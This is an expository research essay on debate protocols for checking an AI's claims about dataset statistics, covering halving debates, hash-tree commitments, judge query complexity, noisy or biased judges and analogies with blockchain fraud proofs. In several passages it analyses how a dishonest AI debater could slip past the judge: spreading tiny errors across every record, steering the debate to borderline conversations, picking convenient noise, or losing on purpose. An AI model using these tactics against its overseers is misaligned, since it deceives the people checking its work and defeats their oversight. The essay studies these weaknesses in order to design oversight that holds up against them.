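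Someone has to assign the numbers, though. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related problem with cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold customers' deposits and want to prove how much they owe in total. Each customer checks that the total includes their own balance. A dishonest exchange could place the customers who are likely to check next to each other, so that nobody looks at most of the list. The paper recommends sorting the entries by their hash values, computed so that the exchange cannot influence the order. The proof for the halving debate holds for any order, so a perfect Bob would not need this protection. But if Bob judges some kinds of conversation better than others, Alice should not choose the order.

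Hash values can also identify the subsets directly. A hash is a string of bits that looks random, so about half of the conversations' hashes begin with 0 and the rest with 1. The second bit divides each group again, and so on. Anyone who has a conversation can compute its hash and see which subset it belongs to. The halves are only roughly equal, typically to within about a thousand conversations at the first step. After 20 bits, some groups still contain several conversations and others none, so a debate may need a few extra steps. Sorting the conversations by hash and then splitting them by number range gives exact halves.

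Dividing the conversations by a meaningful attribute, such as topic, helps the judge assess the debaters' claims. If Alice claims that almost no conversations about self-harm are harmful, the judge may doubt this before she has read any. But topics have unclear boundaries. If Bob picks the conversations about medicines, Alice could argue that the harmful one he has in mind is really about cooking and so belongs to the other half. To prevent this, she would have to state a topic for every conversation in advance, and the judge might then have to decide what a conversation is about as well as whether it is harmful. Attributes that a computer records automatically, such as the date or the language setting, are harder to dispute. But attributes rarely divide a set evenly and seldom single out one conversation, so the debaters would still have to use numbers or hashes for the final divisions.

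### Fixing the records and counts in advance

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a computer check that a record is the original one without storing the whole dataset. To build the tree, the computer hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. In the version that *PrivaDE* (2025) uses for data marketplaces, the hash of a record also covers its position, so nobody can pass off record 14 as record 15.

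With 16 records, four other hashes are enough to connect a record to the root, as a diagram in *A Scalable, Trustworthy Infrastructure for Collaborative Container Repositories* (2018) shows. For conversation 15, these are the hash of conversation 16 and the combined hashes of 13–14, 9–12 and 1–8. The judge's computer hashes conversation 15, combines the result with these four in turn, and checks the final hash against the published root. If anyone has changed a word of the conversation, they will not match. For 1,048,576 conversations, 20 hashes are enough.

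The same tree can carry Alice's counts. Chalkias and colleagues describe such a tree for the exchanges, based on a proposal by Gregory Maxwell. Each record has a value v and a hash h, and each node above holds the sum of the two values below it together with the hash

h = H(v₁ ‖ v₂ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the pieces follow one another. The root then contains the total.

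Maxwell's original version was insecure because it hashed only the sum v₁ + v₂. Suppose two customers own 5 and 7 coins, and the exchange publishes a sum of 7 for the pair. It could tell the first customer that the other owns 2, and tell the second that the other owns 0. Both would find their own balance in the sum, while the exchange hid 5 coins of debt. Hashing v₁ and v₂ separately commits the exchange to the same split for everyone. Without separate hashes, Alice could likewise split the same count differently in different debates.

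Before the debate, Alice publishes the root with her total of 20,972. At each step she reveals the two counts and two hashes below the current node, and a computer checks that they produce the hash she has already published. When Bob reaches a single conversation, Alice's label for it is therefore the one she fixed before the debate.

A perfect Bob would win even if Alice did not commit to her counts in advance, because the proof allows her to invent them during the debate. Against a weaker Bob, though, she could use his choices to decide where to put her errors. Commitment helped the honest side in an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two programs debated which digit an image showed and the judge saw only six pixels. The honest program won 88.9 percent of games when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when it did not. The comparison is loose,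 because the dishonest program committed to a single answer rather than a whole tree of counts.

Computer scientists already use this kind of search to settle disputes about long computations. In the version Irving and colleagues describe for simulations, Alice states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. *Specular* (2022) describes a family of methods for a client with little computing power who hires two servers. If the servers agree, the client accepts their answer, assuming at least one is honest. If they disagree, the client narrows the dispute to one step and runs that step itself. The search works because, as *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) explains, two parties who disagree about a node of a hash tree must also disagree about at least one of the nodes directly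 below it.

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, tested a version for blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose participants all have to verify every computation. Their test program calculated the electricity bills of 100 households from readings taken every minute. It ran for about 10.2 billion instructions, so finding one false instruction takes 34 halvings. One honest participant faced 300 dishonest ones and won the tournament in 128 minutes. Before each of the search's four stages, every participant committed to a series of intermediate states through a root hash. The series held one state for about every 17 million instructions in the first stage, and every state in the short stretch still in dispute in the last. Without these commitments, a dishonest participant could have claimed the correct result and then lost on purpose by lying during the search.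 The same risk arises if a company lets several copies of Alice defend one figure.

These disputes concern computations that give the same result every time. Irving and colleagues point out that their method fails for simulations with random noise, because Alice could choose noise that looks plausible at each step but leads to a very unlikely result. The final check in Nehab and Teixeira's system is also exact, but a person's verdict on a conversation may not be.

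*Proving UTXO Sum Validity for Mass Exits*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, is the closest precedent for a debate about a sum. In the post, users withdraw their money together and claim a total. Each entry in the tree holds one amount and the running total, so amounts of 10, 20 and 15 come with totals of 10, 30 and 45. Two users who disagree move down the tree to the first entry they dispute, and the blockchain compares that entry with the one before it. Alice's prime counts work the same way, since the number of primes below each limit is also a running total.

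A hash tree cannot show that the records in it are genuine. Alice could replace a harmful conversation with a copy of a harmless one before she builds the tree, and every hash would still match. The company therefore has to lock in the records itself, ideally by hashing each conversation as soon as it ends, and let Alice add only the labels and counts.

### What the debaters have to compute

Irving and colleagues also list as a drawback that the debaters have to compute the statistic for every subset that comes up. Alice's first two counts cover the whole dataset, so she needs a label for each of the 1,048,576 conversations before the debate begins. These labels and the 1,048,575 sums above them make a complete tree of 2,097,151 numbers. During the debate the judge sees only 41 of these numbers, the total and two for each of the 20 steps.

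An ordinary computer can produce two million of the sums and hashes in seconds. Most of the computation goes into the labels, and Bob needs his own set unless he has some other way to tell which half is false. Alice and Bob together make about 2.1 million predictions so that the judge has to judge only one item, instead of the 299 that a random check of Alice's labels would take. This is worthwhile if predictions take little computation and the judge's time is scarce, or if the error is too small for random checks to find.

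The debaters' work can also be far from feasible, as it is when they have to count primes. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of up to n bits, which is much faster than testing every number. For 200 bits, that is still about 10³⁰ steps, more than any existing computer could finish, although the judge would only have to follow 200 rounds and test one number.

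## How many rounds a debate about a mean needs

Irving and colleagues wrote that questions resting on statistics are "forced to have at least logarithmic depth", even if the statistic is only a mean. The halving debate fits this description, since it takes 20 rounds for 2^20 conversations and one more each time the dataset doubles. If Alice splits the disputed set into more than two parts, the debate takes fewer rounds, and with enough parts it takes only one.

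The logarithm could describe the number of rounds, the amount of text the debaters write, or the number of bits the judge reads. In a halving debate all three are small, so there was little reason to distinguish them. Wider splits reduce the number of rounds but increase the amount of text. Only the number of bits the judge reads must be at least logarithmic at any width.

### Wider splits

At width q, a dataset of n records takes log n / log q rounds, and Alice writes q counts in each of them. For the 1,048,576 conversations this gives:

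| Width | Rounds | Counts Alice writes | Length of these counts in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 420 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 32 | 4 | 128 | 1,088 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the last column, each count has just enough bits to represent every value it could take. For example, a batch of 1,024 conversations contains between 0 and 1,024 harmful ones, so its count needs 11 bits.

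Splitting into quarters is better than halving, because it takes half as many rounds and no more text. With more than four parts, Alice has to write more to save rounds. At width 32, her counts still fit on a page or two. At width 1,048,576, she labels every conversation, and a computer has to add up the labels.

Bob writes 20 bits in total at every width, because his choices have to single out one conversation from 1,048,576, and that takes at least 20 bits. At width 2 he picks a half 20 times, using one bit each time. At width 32 he makes four choices of five bits each, and at width 1,024 he makes two choices of ten bits each.

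This explains when the 2018 statement is right. If the judge will read only one conversation, the exchange must contain at least 20 bits to identify that conversation. If the two debaters together may write at most b bits per round, they need at least 20/b rounds. Irving and colleagues had short statements in mind, partly for safety. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge, and that Bob could expose a longer attempt while it was under way. A table of counts that a program checks gives Alice little room for manipulation, so the case for short statements is weaker here.

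A person judging a long debate may be able to follow only a few statements at a time. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge understands any three in a row. In theory that is enough, but they suspect that people would make more mistakes this way. A halving debate suits such a judge fairly well, since each step involves only one count and the two counts it splits into.

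Swapping roles halves the number of rounds without dividing the data into more parts at each step. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes this for Arbitrum, a system that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and settles disputes about the results by a similar search. A challenger who picks a disputed section also publishes their own division of it, which the other side then attacks, so each message contains both a choice and a new split. In the debate about harmful conversations, Bob would name a half, give his own count for it and split that count, and Alice would then have to find the false part in his figures.

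### How little the judge can read

In a debate of width 1,048,576, Alice writes all the labels at once and Bob points to a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add cross-examination, in which Alice also writes out the addition and Bob may point to any single step of it. They define debate query complexity to measure how much the judge has to read.

Let f be a function that maps n input bits to a single bit. In the running example, each input bit is the judge's verdict on one conversation. The company's limit of 2.5 percent is 26,214.4 conversations, so f(x) = 1 if at least 26,215 of the bits are 1, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing bits, up to a length k fixed in advance. The judge then reads ℓ bits from the input or the debate and announces a result. She reads the bits one at a time and can choose each one based on what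 she has already read.

Such a debate is valid for f if the honest side can always force the right result:

- If f(x) = 0, Alice has a first bit such that for every reply by Bob she has a second bit, and so on, after which the judge announces 0.
- If f(x) = 1, Bob has a reply to every first bit of Alice's, then a reply to every second bit, and so on, after which the judge announces 1.

The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which a valid debate exists. The definition doesn't limit the debate's length.

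The minimum of log₂ n bits, for a function that depends on all n of its input bits, comes from counting the places the judge could look. She begins at one fixed place. The bit there is 0 or 1, so there are at most two places she might read next, then at most four, and so on. With ℓ bits, all her possible paths together cover at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1

places. If conversation i is not one of them, the verdict on it can never affect the judge's result, whatever the debaters write. Perfect play always leads to f(x), so f could not depend on conversation i either.

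But f depends on every conversation, because if exactly 26,214 of the others are harmful, the verdict on conversation i determines whether the company withdraws the system. All 1,048,576 conversations must therefore be among the 2^ℓ − 1 places, so ℓ must be at least 21, one more than log₂ n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that randomness hardly reduces how much the judge must read. A judge who reads at random places and may err in up to a third of cases still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for the million conversations. This is consistent with the finding that the size of a random sample barely depends on the size of the dataset. A sample can distinguish 2 percent from 3 percent, but the logarithmic bound applies to computing f exactly, even when a single conversation decides the result.

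### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge needs only a few bits more than this minimum. They describe the computation of f as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, or accepts.
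3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's value for it, and the two values that go into it. If one of these comes straight from the data, she looks it up there.

Bob wins if the three values are inconsistent. He also wins if he points to the last gate and Alice's value for it is 1, because 1 is the answer he argues for. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Suppose the true answer is 1. If Alice computed every gate correctly, the last gate would show 1 and Bob could point to it. If the last gate shows 0, at least one gate must be wrong, and Bob can point to that one. If the true answer is 0, Alice writes the correct values and Bob has nothing to attack. A circuit of s gates needs log₂ s bits for Bob's choice, plus three bits for the values, so

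DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

A counting circuit needs about five gates per conversation. Its main component is the full adder, a group of five gates that adds three bits and writes the sum as a two-digit binary number. Each full adder turns three bits into two, so about a million of them reduce a million verdicts to the 21 binary digits of the total. A few dozen more gates compare the total with 26,214. The whole circuit has about 5.2 million gates, so Bob needs 23 bits to name one, and the judge reads 26 bits in all. The true minimum therefore lies between 21 and 26 bits.

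Alice could use a clumsier method of counting, updating a running tally after each conversation. Each update takes about 42 gates, and the judge reads only slightly more, 29 bits instead of 26. But the circuit for the running tally is about a million gates deep. In the other debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters walk from the last gate down to one input and the judge reads one bit per level, so she would read about a million bits. Cross-examination avoids this because Bob can jump directly to any gate, but it requires Alice to write out the entire computation.

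Better lower bounds would be hard to prove. If someone showed that a function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs log₂ n + 6 bits, they would also have shown that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n, and improving on it would be a breakthrough.

### What a logarithmic judge can settle

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers far more than counting. It shows that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a helpful text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

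One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's computation. In the original PSPACE result, the polynomial-time judge might have to read the whole debate. So after the debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a false gate. Because the computation has size polynomial in n, Bob can identify the gate with O(log n) bits.

The other half starts with a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits, for some number a. Across all her possible paths, there are fewer than n^a places she could read. The debaters can skip any round she would never read, with an honest debater imagining some reply from the opponent in that round and continuing from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table listing where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits then has only polynomially many rows, so it can serve as the helpful text.

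The theorem assumes that both debaters are all-powerful. For a hard problem in PSPACE, they would have to play a long game perfectly, which no real system can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge has to read when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters do not know. They also ask whether the amount the judge reads grows only logarithmically in debates between real language models. For a mean over a million records, the debaters need much less power. The circuit has a few million gates, which an ordinary computer can evaluate in well under a second, so the debaters only need to be good at predicting the judge's verdicts.

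### From bits to item judgements

At most two of the 26 bits in the cross-examination are verdicts on conversations, because a gate has only two inputs. If Bob points to a gate in the middle of the addition, the judge compares three of Alice's values and doesn't read any conversations.

Alice can reduce this to one by writing down her labels as separate lines before she adds them. Bob then disputes either a label, which takes one item judgement to settle, or a gate, which takes none. The number of lines grows to about 6.3 million, but 23 bits are still enough to identify any one of them.

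*Refereed Learning* (2025), a theoretical study of a verifier who faces two competing provers, gives a more general result of this kind. It shows how to change any such protocol so that the verifier queries the oracle at most once, while the provers make the other queries and report the answers. When their reports agree, she can rely on them, because one of the provers is honest. When they differ, she queries the oracle herself and knows from then on which prover to believe. The provers have to communicate more and do more work under the changed protocol. The result requires an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, as a program would.

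Every debate in the table therefore needs one item judgement, whatever its width. A company that cares mainly about the judge's time can choose the width based on other factors, such as the length of Alice's statements or how long the exchange takes.

### Other statistics

A debate about a maximum needs only two statements, like a debate about where to go on holiday. Suppose the judge rates every conversation for harm from 0 to 100, and Alice claims that the worst one scores 80 and shows it to the judge. If there is a worse one, Bob shows that. The judge therefore makes at most two item judgements. The number of records affects only how much the judge reads, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, because Bob needs 20 bits to name one conversation out of a million.

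Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification on the task of finding the best of many options. Amplification is a related training method in which a model answers a question by asking copies of itself smaller questions. If a person can only compare two options at a time, amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Debate needs depth two because Bob can point directly to an option that beats Alice's. This advantage disappears if the model that asks the smaller questions also learns to expose false answers, as Bob does. So the depth a question needs depends partly on whether an opponent may choose which part to examine.

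Bob cannot refute a mean with one conversation, but many other statistics reduce to the same kind of count:

- **A median.** A value m is a median if at most half of the records lie below it and at most half lie above it. Alice states both counts. If m is wrong, at least one count exceeds half the dataset, so Alice has to misstate it, and Bob says which.
- **A mean of ratings.** If the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 100, their sum equals the number of records rated at least 1, plus the number rated at least 2, and so on up to 100. Alice states these 100 counts, and Bob picks a false one.
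- **A variance.** The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Alice states the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, and if the variance is false, so is one of these sums.

In each case, Bob makes one extra choice, which leads to an ordinary debate about a count or a sum. If every record is 0 or 1, a debate about the variance does not need this choice, because the variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones.

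Breaking ratings down into counts means the judge's final question is yes-or-no, such as whether a conversation deserves at least 37 points, but a one-point error is still as easy to miss.

### Datasets too large to write down

In all these cases Alice could in principle write out a label for every record, but she can't do that for primes or for everything a user might type. Suppose she claims to know how many 25-character prompts would make the company's system give a harmful answer. At 8 bits per character, there are 2^200 such prompts. A halving debate takes 200 rounds, and a debate of width 1,024 takes 20 rounds and 20,480 counts in total. To finish in four rounds, Alice would have to write 2^50 counts, or about 10^15, in each round.

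Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that even a cleverer protocol could settle such counts in a fixed number of rounds. Irving and colleagues match each fixed number of turns with one level of the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes of problems, and more turns let debate reach a higher level. In 1991, Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the hierarchy.

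If every level of the hierarchy adds something, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no fixed number of turns is enough for exact counts in general. Suppose ten turns were enough. A debater could state the counts that Toda's algorithm uses, and the debate could check them. About eleven turns would then settle every problem that a debate of 100 or 1,000 turns can settle, so the higher levels would add nothing. A particular set may still have a structure that makes it easy to count.

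Approximate counts are easier. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a low, fixed level of the hierarchy is enough to determine a count to within any fixed percentage. Suppose Alice claims there are 2^100 harmful prompts, but the true number is 1.5 times as large. Only about one prompt in 10^30 is harmful, so a random sample would practically never contain one. In a simplified version of Stockmeyer's idea, Bob wins as follows.

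The debate uses lists of 20 harmful prompts instead of single prompts, so a count that is 1.5 times as large gives 1.5^20, or about 3,325, times as many lists. The judge draws a random hash function and accepts only lists whose hash value is below a cut-off. She sets the cut-off so that about 58 lists would pass on average if Bob were right, and about 0.017 if Alice were right. Bob has to show one list that passes. If he is right, he can do so with a probability of at least 98 percent. If Alice is right, the chance that any such list exists is below 2 percent. Alice then names a prompt on Bob's list that she considers harmless, and the judge checks that prompt.

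This takes a few messages and one judgement of a single item, however large the set is. Longer lists reveal smaller differences, but detecting an error of one prompt in 2^100 would take lists of roughly 2^100 entries. Bob also has to find a list that passes. Trying lists at random would take far more attempts than any computer could make, so this debate again depends on all-powerful debaters.

### What rounds cost in practice

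Programs already carry out long disputes by repeated halving, with large sums of money at stake. Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and publish only the results there. Ethereum accepts a result unless someone objects in time. If someone objects, according to Optimism's official specification, *Fault Dispute Game*, the two sides halve the disputed history until a single machine instruction remains, and a program on Ethereum runs that instruction. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a similar search at three levels, in which the parties find the disputed block of transactions, then a range of 2^23 instructions within it, then one instruction.

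Both systems publish their settings. The figures for Optimism are defaults from its *Fault proofs reference*, and individual chains can change them. The deposits for Arbitrum are the ones Arbitrum recommends for its main chain. ETH is Ethereum's currency.

| | Optimism | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dispute | 73 levels | up to 2^69 steps |
| Time limits | 3.5 days per side, then 3.5 days until the result is final | about 7 days to object, then up to 7 days for the dispute |
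| Deposits | 0.08 ETH for a move at the top, rising to 60 ETH at the bottom | 3,600 ETH to publish a result; 555 and 79 ETH for disputes at the two finer levels |

These disputes take days, but the number of rounds accounts for little of that time. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that one side needs several hours to make all its moves. The rest of the time limit, about a week, guards against censorship, in which an attacker keeps the honest side's messages off the blockchain. Each side has a chess clock that runs only during its turns, so an honest side gets a week of protection for the whole dispute. If each move had a one-week deadline instead, a dispute with 20 moves per side could last most of a year.

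More rounds do give a censor more opportunities. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, analyse an attacker who bribes the operators that assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. If the time limit spans T blocks and the defender needs N moves, the attacker can be sure of winning only with a budget of at least

(T − N + 1) / N

times the defender's. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or about 50,400 in a week. With 20 moves to make, the defender is safe unless the attacker has about 2,500 times as much money. With two moves, the factor is about 25,000. This is the simplest of their models, in which each operator accepts the higher bid, but it shows how wider splits could allow a shorter time limit.

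Arbitrum also estimates the cost of delay, because a dispute holds up everyone who wants to move money back to Ethereum. In October 2024 about 3.4 billion dollars could have been waiting, and at 5 percent interest a week's delay would have cost the owners about 3.27 million dollars. Arbitrum based its recommended deposit for publishing a result on this figure, so that anyone who causes the delay with a false claim loses at least as much. Optimism's deposits rise by about 9.5 percent with each level. A dispute that goes through every level requires about 691 ETH from the two sides together, of which the first 20 levels account for about 5 ETH and the last four for about 210.

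The worst delays come from holding disputes one after another. In Arbitrum's earlier system, each participant could take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack in which one participant defends a false result while N − 1 accomplices defend the true one. The accomplices challenge the liar in turn, use up their time and lose on purpose, so an honest participant has to wait for roughly 2N time limits, or about 20 weeks with ten attackers. Arbitrum therefore restricted disputes to a list of approved participants. The current system runs all disputes at once. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to introduce it, states that a result will take at most two periods of about 6.4 days, plus two days for emergency intervention and a little computing time.

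In the company's debate, nobody can block Bob's messages and both debaters can prepare their labels beforehand, so 20 rounds between two programs would take minutes at most. But if a human judge has to approve every step and looks at one split a day, a halving debate takes 20 working days, while a debate of width 1,024 takes two.

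## When the judge's verdicts are noisy or biased

Every debate ends with the judge's verdict on one record, and the halving proof assumes that this verdict is right. If the records have graded scores, Alice can arrange for a false last claim to be almost true, whereas with yes-or-no records it would at least be plainly false.

### Errors spread too thinly to see

Suppose the company asks for the average severity of its conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. The true mean is 0.30, and Alice claims 0.31 by adding 0.01 to the score of every conversation. Her figures for both halves and every smaller part are then 0.01 too high, so it makes no difference which parts Bob names. After 20 steps, Alice says that some conversation scores 0.31 when its true score is 0.30, and no person can tell the two scores apart.

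The judge could collect many ratings of that conversation and average them. If single ratings scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.1, she needs (2 × 1.645 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or about 1,080 ratings, to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent. She could also skip the debate, draw 1,080 conversations at random, rate each one once and compare the ratings with Alice's published scores. The average difference is 0.01 either way because every record is equally wrong, so Bob's search doesn't reduce the number of ratings she needs.

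Rating a random sample of 1,080 conversations is safer than rating one conversation 1,080 times. A judge who misreads a conversation will probably misread it the same way next time, so repeated ratings of it are hardly independent. Across different conversations, her ratings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors mostly cancel out.

The judge's mistakes don't cancel out when she gives yes-or-no verdicts about something rare, because they then fall mostly in one direction. Suppose she misjudges 1 percent of harmful conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 2 percent of conversations are truly harmful, she will label 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.96 percent, as harmful, since nearly all her mistakes are false alarms. With a cut-off at 2.5 percent, she would reject an honest Alice unless she knew her error rates and corrected for them.

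Noise also lets Alice make a small error on each of many yes-or-no records. If people disagree about a conversation, the most accurate label for it is a probability. In an extreme case, every conversation has a 3 percent chance that a randomly chosen judge calls it harmful, and Alice says 2 percent for each. When the debate reaches a single conversation, exposing her error takes about 2,600 verdicts on it, the same number that plain sampling would need without a debate.

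### How the judge's errors add up

A judge who has to approve every step of a debate can make a mistake at each one. She might have to do this if Alice divides the conversations by topic. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, she gets all 20 steps of a halving debate right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. At 10 percent per step, the probability falls to 12 percent. If software checks the divisions and the sums instead, only her verdict on the last conversation can be wrong, so an error rate of 1 percent gives 99 percent reliability.

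Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes carries out her checks incorrectly. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim gets through one check with probability at most

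1 − c(1 − q).

When a claim must pass several checks in a row, these factors multiply, so each added check makes a false claim less likely to survive. But a true claim must pass every check too, and its chance of surviving is only guaranteed to be at least the product of the c's, multiplied by the chances that the AI system answers each question adequately. Adding checks therefore also raises the risk of rejecting a true claim.

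In one example, a person checks the product of two matrices. She can multiply them herself, which catches every false product if she makes no mistakes, or she can run five quick random tests, each of which a false product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues want her to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones. Direct multiplication misses the first target, with a bound of 6.2 percent. The five tests meet both, with 3.3 and 91.1 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues assume how reliably people do each check instead of measuring it. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet both targets.

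The same formulas show that judge error affects the two ways of checking Alice's yes-or-no labels very differently. In a halving debate with software for the arithmetic, a judge with c = 0.99 makes one decisive check, and the result is right 99 percent of the time. In the random check of 299 labels, the judge rejects Alice at the first mismatch. Even if all of Alice's labels are right, the chance that the judge agrees with every one is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent, so a 1 percent error rate makes that rule almost useless. A simple repair is to ask eight more people whenever a mismatch turns up and go with the majority. An honest Alice can expect about three false mismatches, which would add about 24 verdicts to the original 299.

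Majorities are powerful if the judges err independently. Suppose each of nine judges is right 90 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹,

or about 0.0009. Nine judges together are therefore right about 99.9 percent of the time. A halving debate needs this panel only once, so it costs nine item judgements. Even if the panel had to approve all 20 steps, it would get every one right with a probability of 98 percent.

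The panel is much less reliable on borderline conversations. If 55 percent of people would call a conversation harmful, a majority of the nine panelists will do so only 62 percent of the time. A debater with a losing case would try to end the debate on such a conversation, where the verdict is close to a coin toss.

### A debate for verdicts that vary at random

One way to deal with borderline records is to let Alice state how likely each answer is instead of requiring a definite answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, published at ICML 2024) gives a protocol of this kind. It models human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers 1 with a fixed probability for each question and gives a new, independent answer each time the question is asked.

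The debate is about a procedure M with T small steps, some of which are questions to the oracle. Each step produces one bit. Alice claims that M ends with a 1 at least two thirds of the time, while Bob says it does so less than a third of the time. They go through the steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
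3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate here if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then collects many answers to this one question. Alice wins if the share of 1s is close to what she stated, and loses if it is not.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it.

The joint coin-flipping in the second step fixes a weakness of the 2018 method by stopping Alice from choosing convenient noise. The sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control the result alone. To keep the numbers independent, each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy that has no access to the first number.

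Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, but people may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a clear flaw. Neither debater has to claim that the study is definitely flawed or sound.

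Bob's right to stop protects him only against errors that the judge can detect. Alice could shift every probability by about 1/T, far too little to notice, and over T steps these shifts could still change the result completely. This is the same trick as adding 0.01 to every score. The protocol therefore works only for procedures in which small errors don't accumulate too much, and a number K measures how much they do. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other. M is K-Lipschitz at O if

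max over x of |P(M with O gives 1) − P(M with O′ gives 1)| < K · max over z of |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|,

where x runs over the inputs to M and z over the questions to the oracle. In words, if nobody changes the probability for any single question by more than ε, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times ε.

The judge has to check Alice's probability to within a tolerance proportional to 1/K, so the judge's effort is of order K², as in plain sampling. If K stays the same, this effort does not depend on T, so a procedure with a billion steps takes the judge no more work than one with a thousand. The debaters do more work, of order K²T log T, because they have to estimate the probability at every step.

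The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. The judge collects 192 d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that comes to about 20 million answers, 19 times as many as judging each of the company's conversations once. Even with that many answers, the right side wins only three times out of five, so the debate has to run many times before the majority of outcomes is reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check a version of the theorem with other constants. The theorem establishes how the judge's work grows, and it guarantees a reduction in that work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

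### What K is for a mean

We can use the definition to estimate K for a claim about a mean. The estimate depends on how the procedure turns the verdicts into a result.

Suppose M draws one conversation at random and reports the judge's verdict on it. Let pᵢ be the probability that she calls conversation i harmful. M then gives a 1 with probability

(1/N) Σ pᵢ,

which is the harmful share itself. If no pᵢ changes by more than ε, neither does their average, so K is about 1. That is as good as it gets, but this M asks the judge only one question, so there is nothing for a debate to save. It also produces a 1 only 2 or 3 percent of the time, and the theorem distinguishes probabilities above two thirds from those below one third. To tell 2 from 3 percent, someone would have to run M thousands of times and count the 1s, which is plain sampling again.

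Suppose instead that M collects a verdict on all N conversations and gives a 1 if the harmful share is above 2.5 percent. If the verdicts are independent, their total has the variance Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Nv, where v is the average variance of a single verdict. For large N, the total is roughly normally distributed. Raising every pᵢ by a tiny ε raises the expected total by Nε, or ε√(N/v) standard deviations. When the expected share lies right at the cut-off, the normal curve is at its highest, about 0.4, so the probability of a 1 rises by

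0.4 · ε · √(N/v).

K is therefore at least about 0.4 √(N/v). A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so K is at least 0.8 √N, or about 820 for the million conversations. K² is then at least 0.64 N, before including the large constants. Since M takes at least N steps, K does not grow more slowly than √T, so the saving disappears.

K does not grow with the dataset if the true share is known to lie well away from the cut-off. With a margin of half a percentage point and a million verdicts, chance alone practically never pushes the total across the line. Changing the result would require shifting the probabilities by about 0.005, so K is about 1/0.005, or 200. But K² is then 40,000, while plain sampling took 9,500 item judgements to tell 2 percent from 2.5. Both numbers grow with the inverse square of the margin, so plain sampling would keep its advantage with a larger dataset or a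 narrower margin.

If this derivation is right, the protocol offers little for a simple mean. It is more useful for long procedures like the caffeine review, where later questions depend on earlier answers and the judge can't just sample the steps.

### When the judge is wrong in the same places every time

A stochastic oracle is right on average by definition, because its probabilities are the truth that Alice has to match. People can also be wrong about a question every time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to extend their results to that case.

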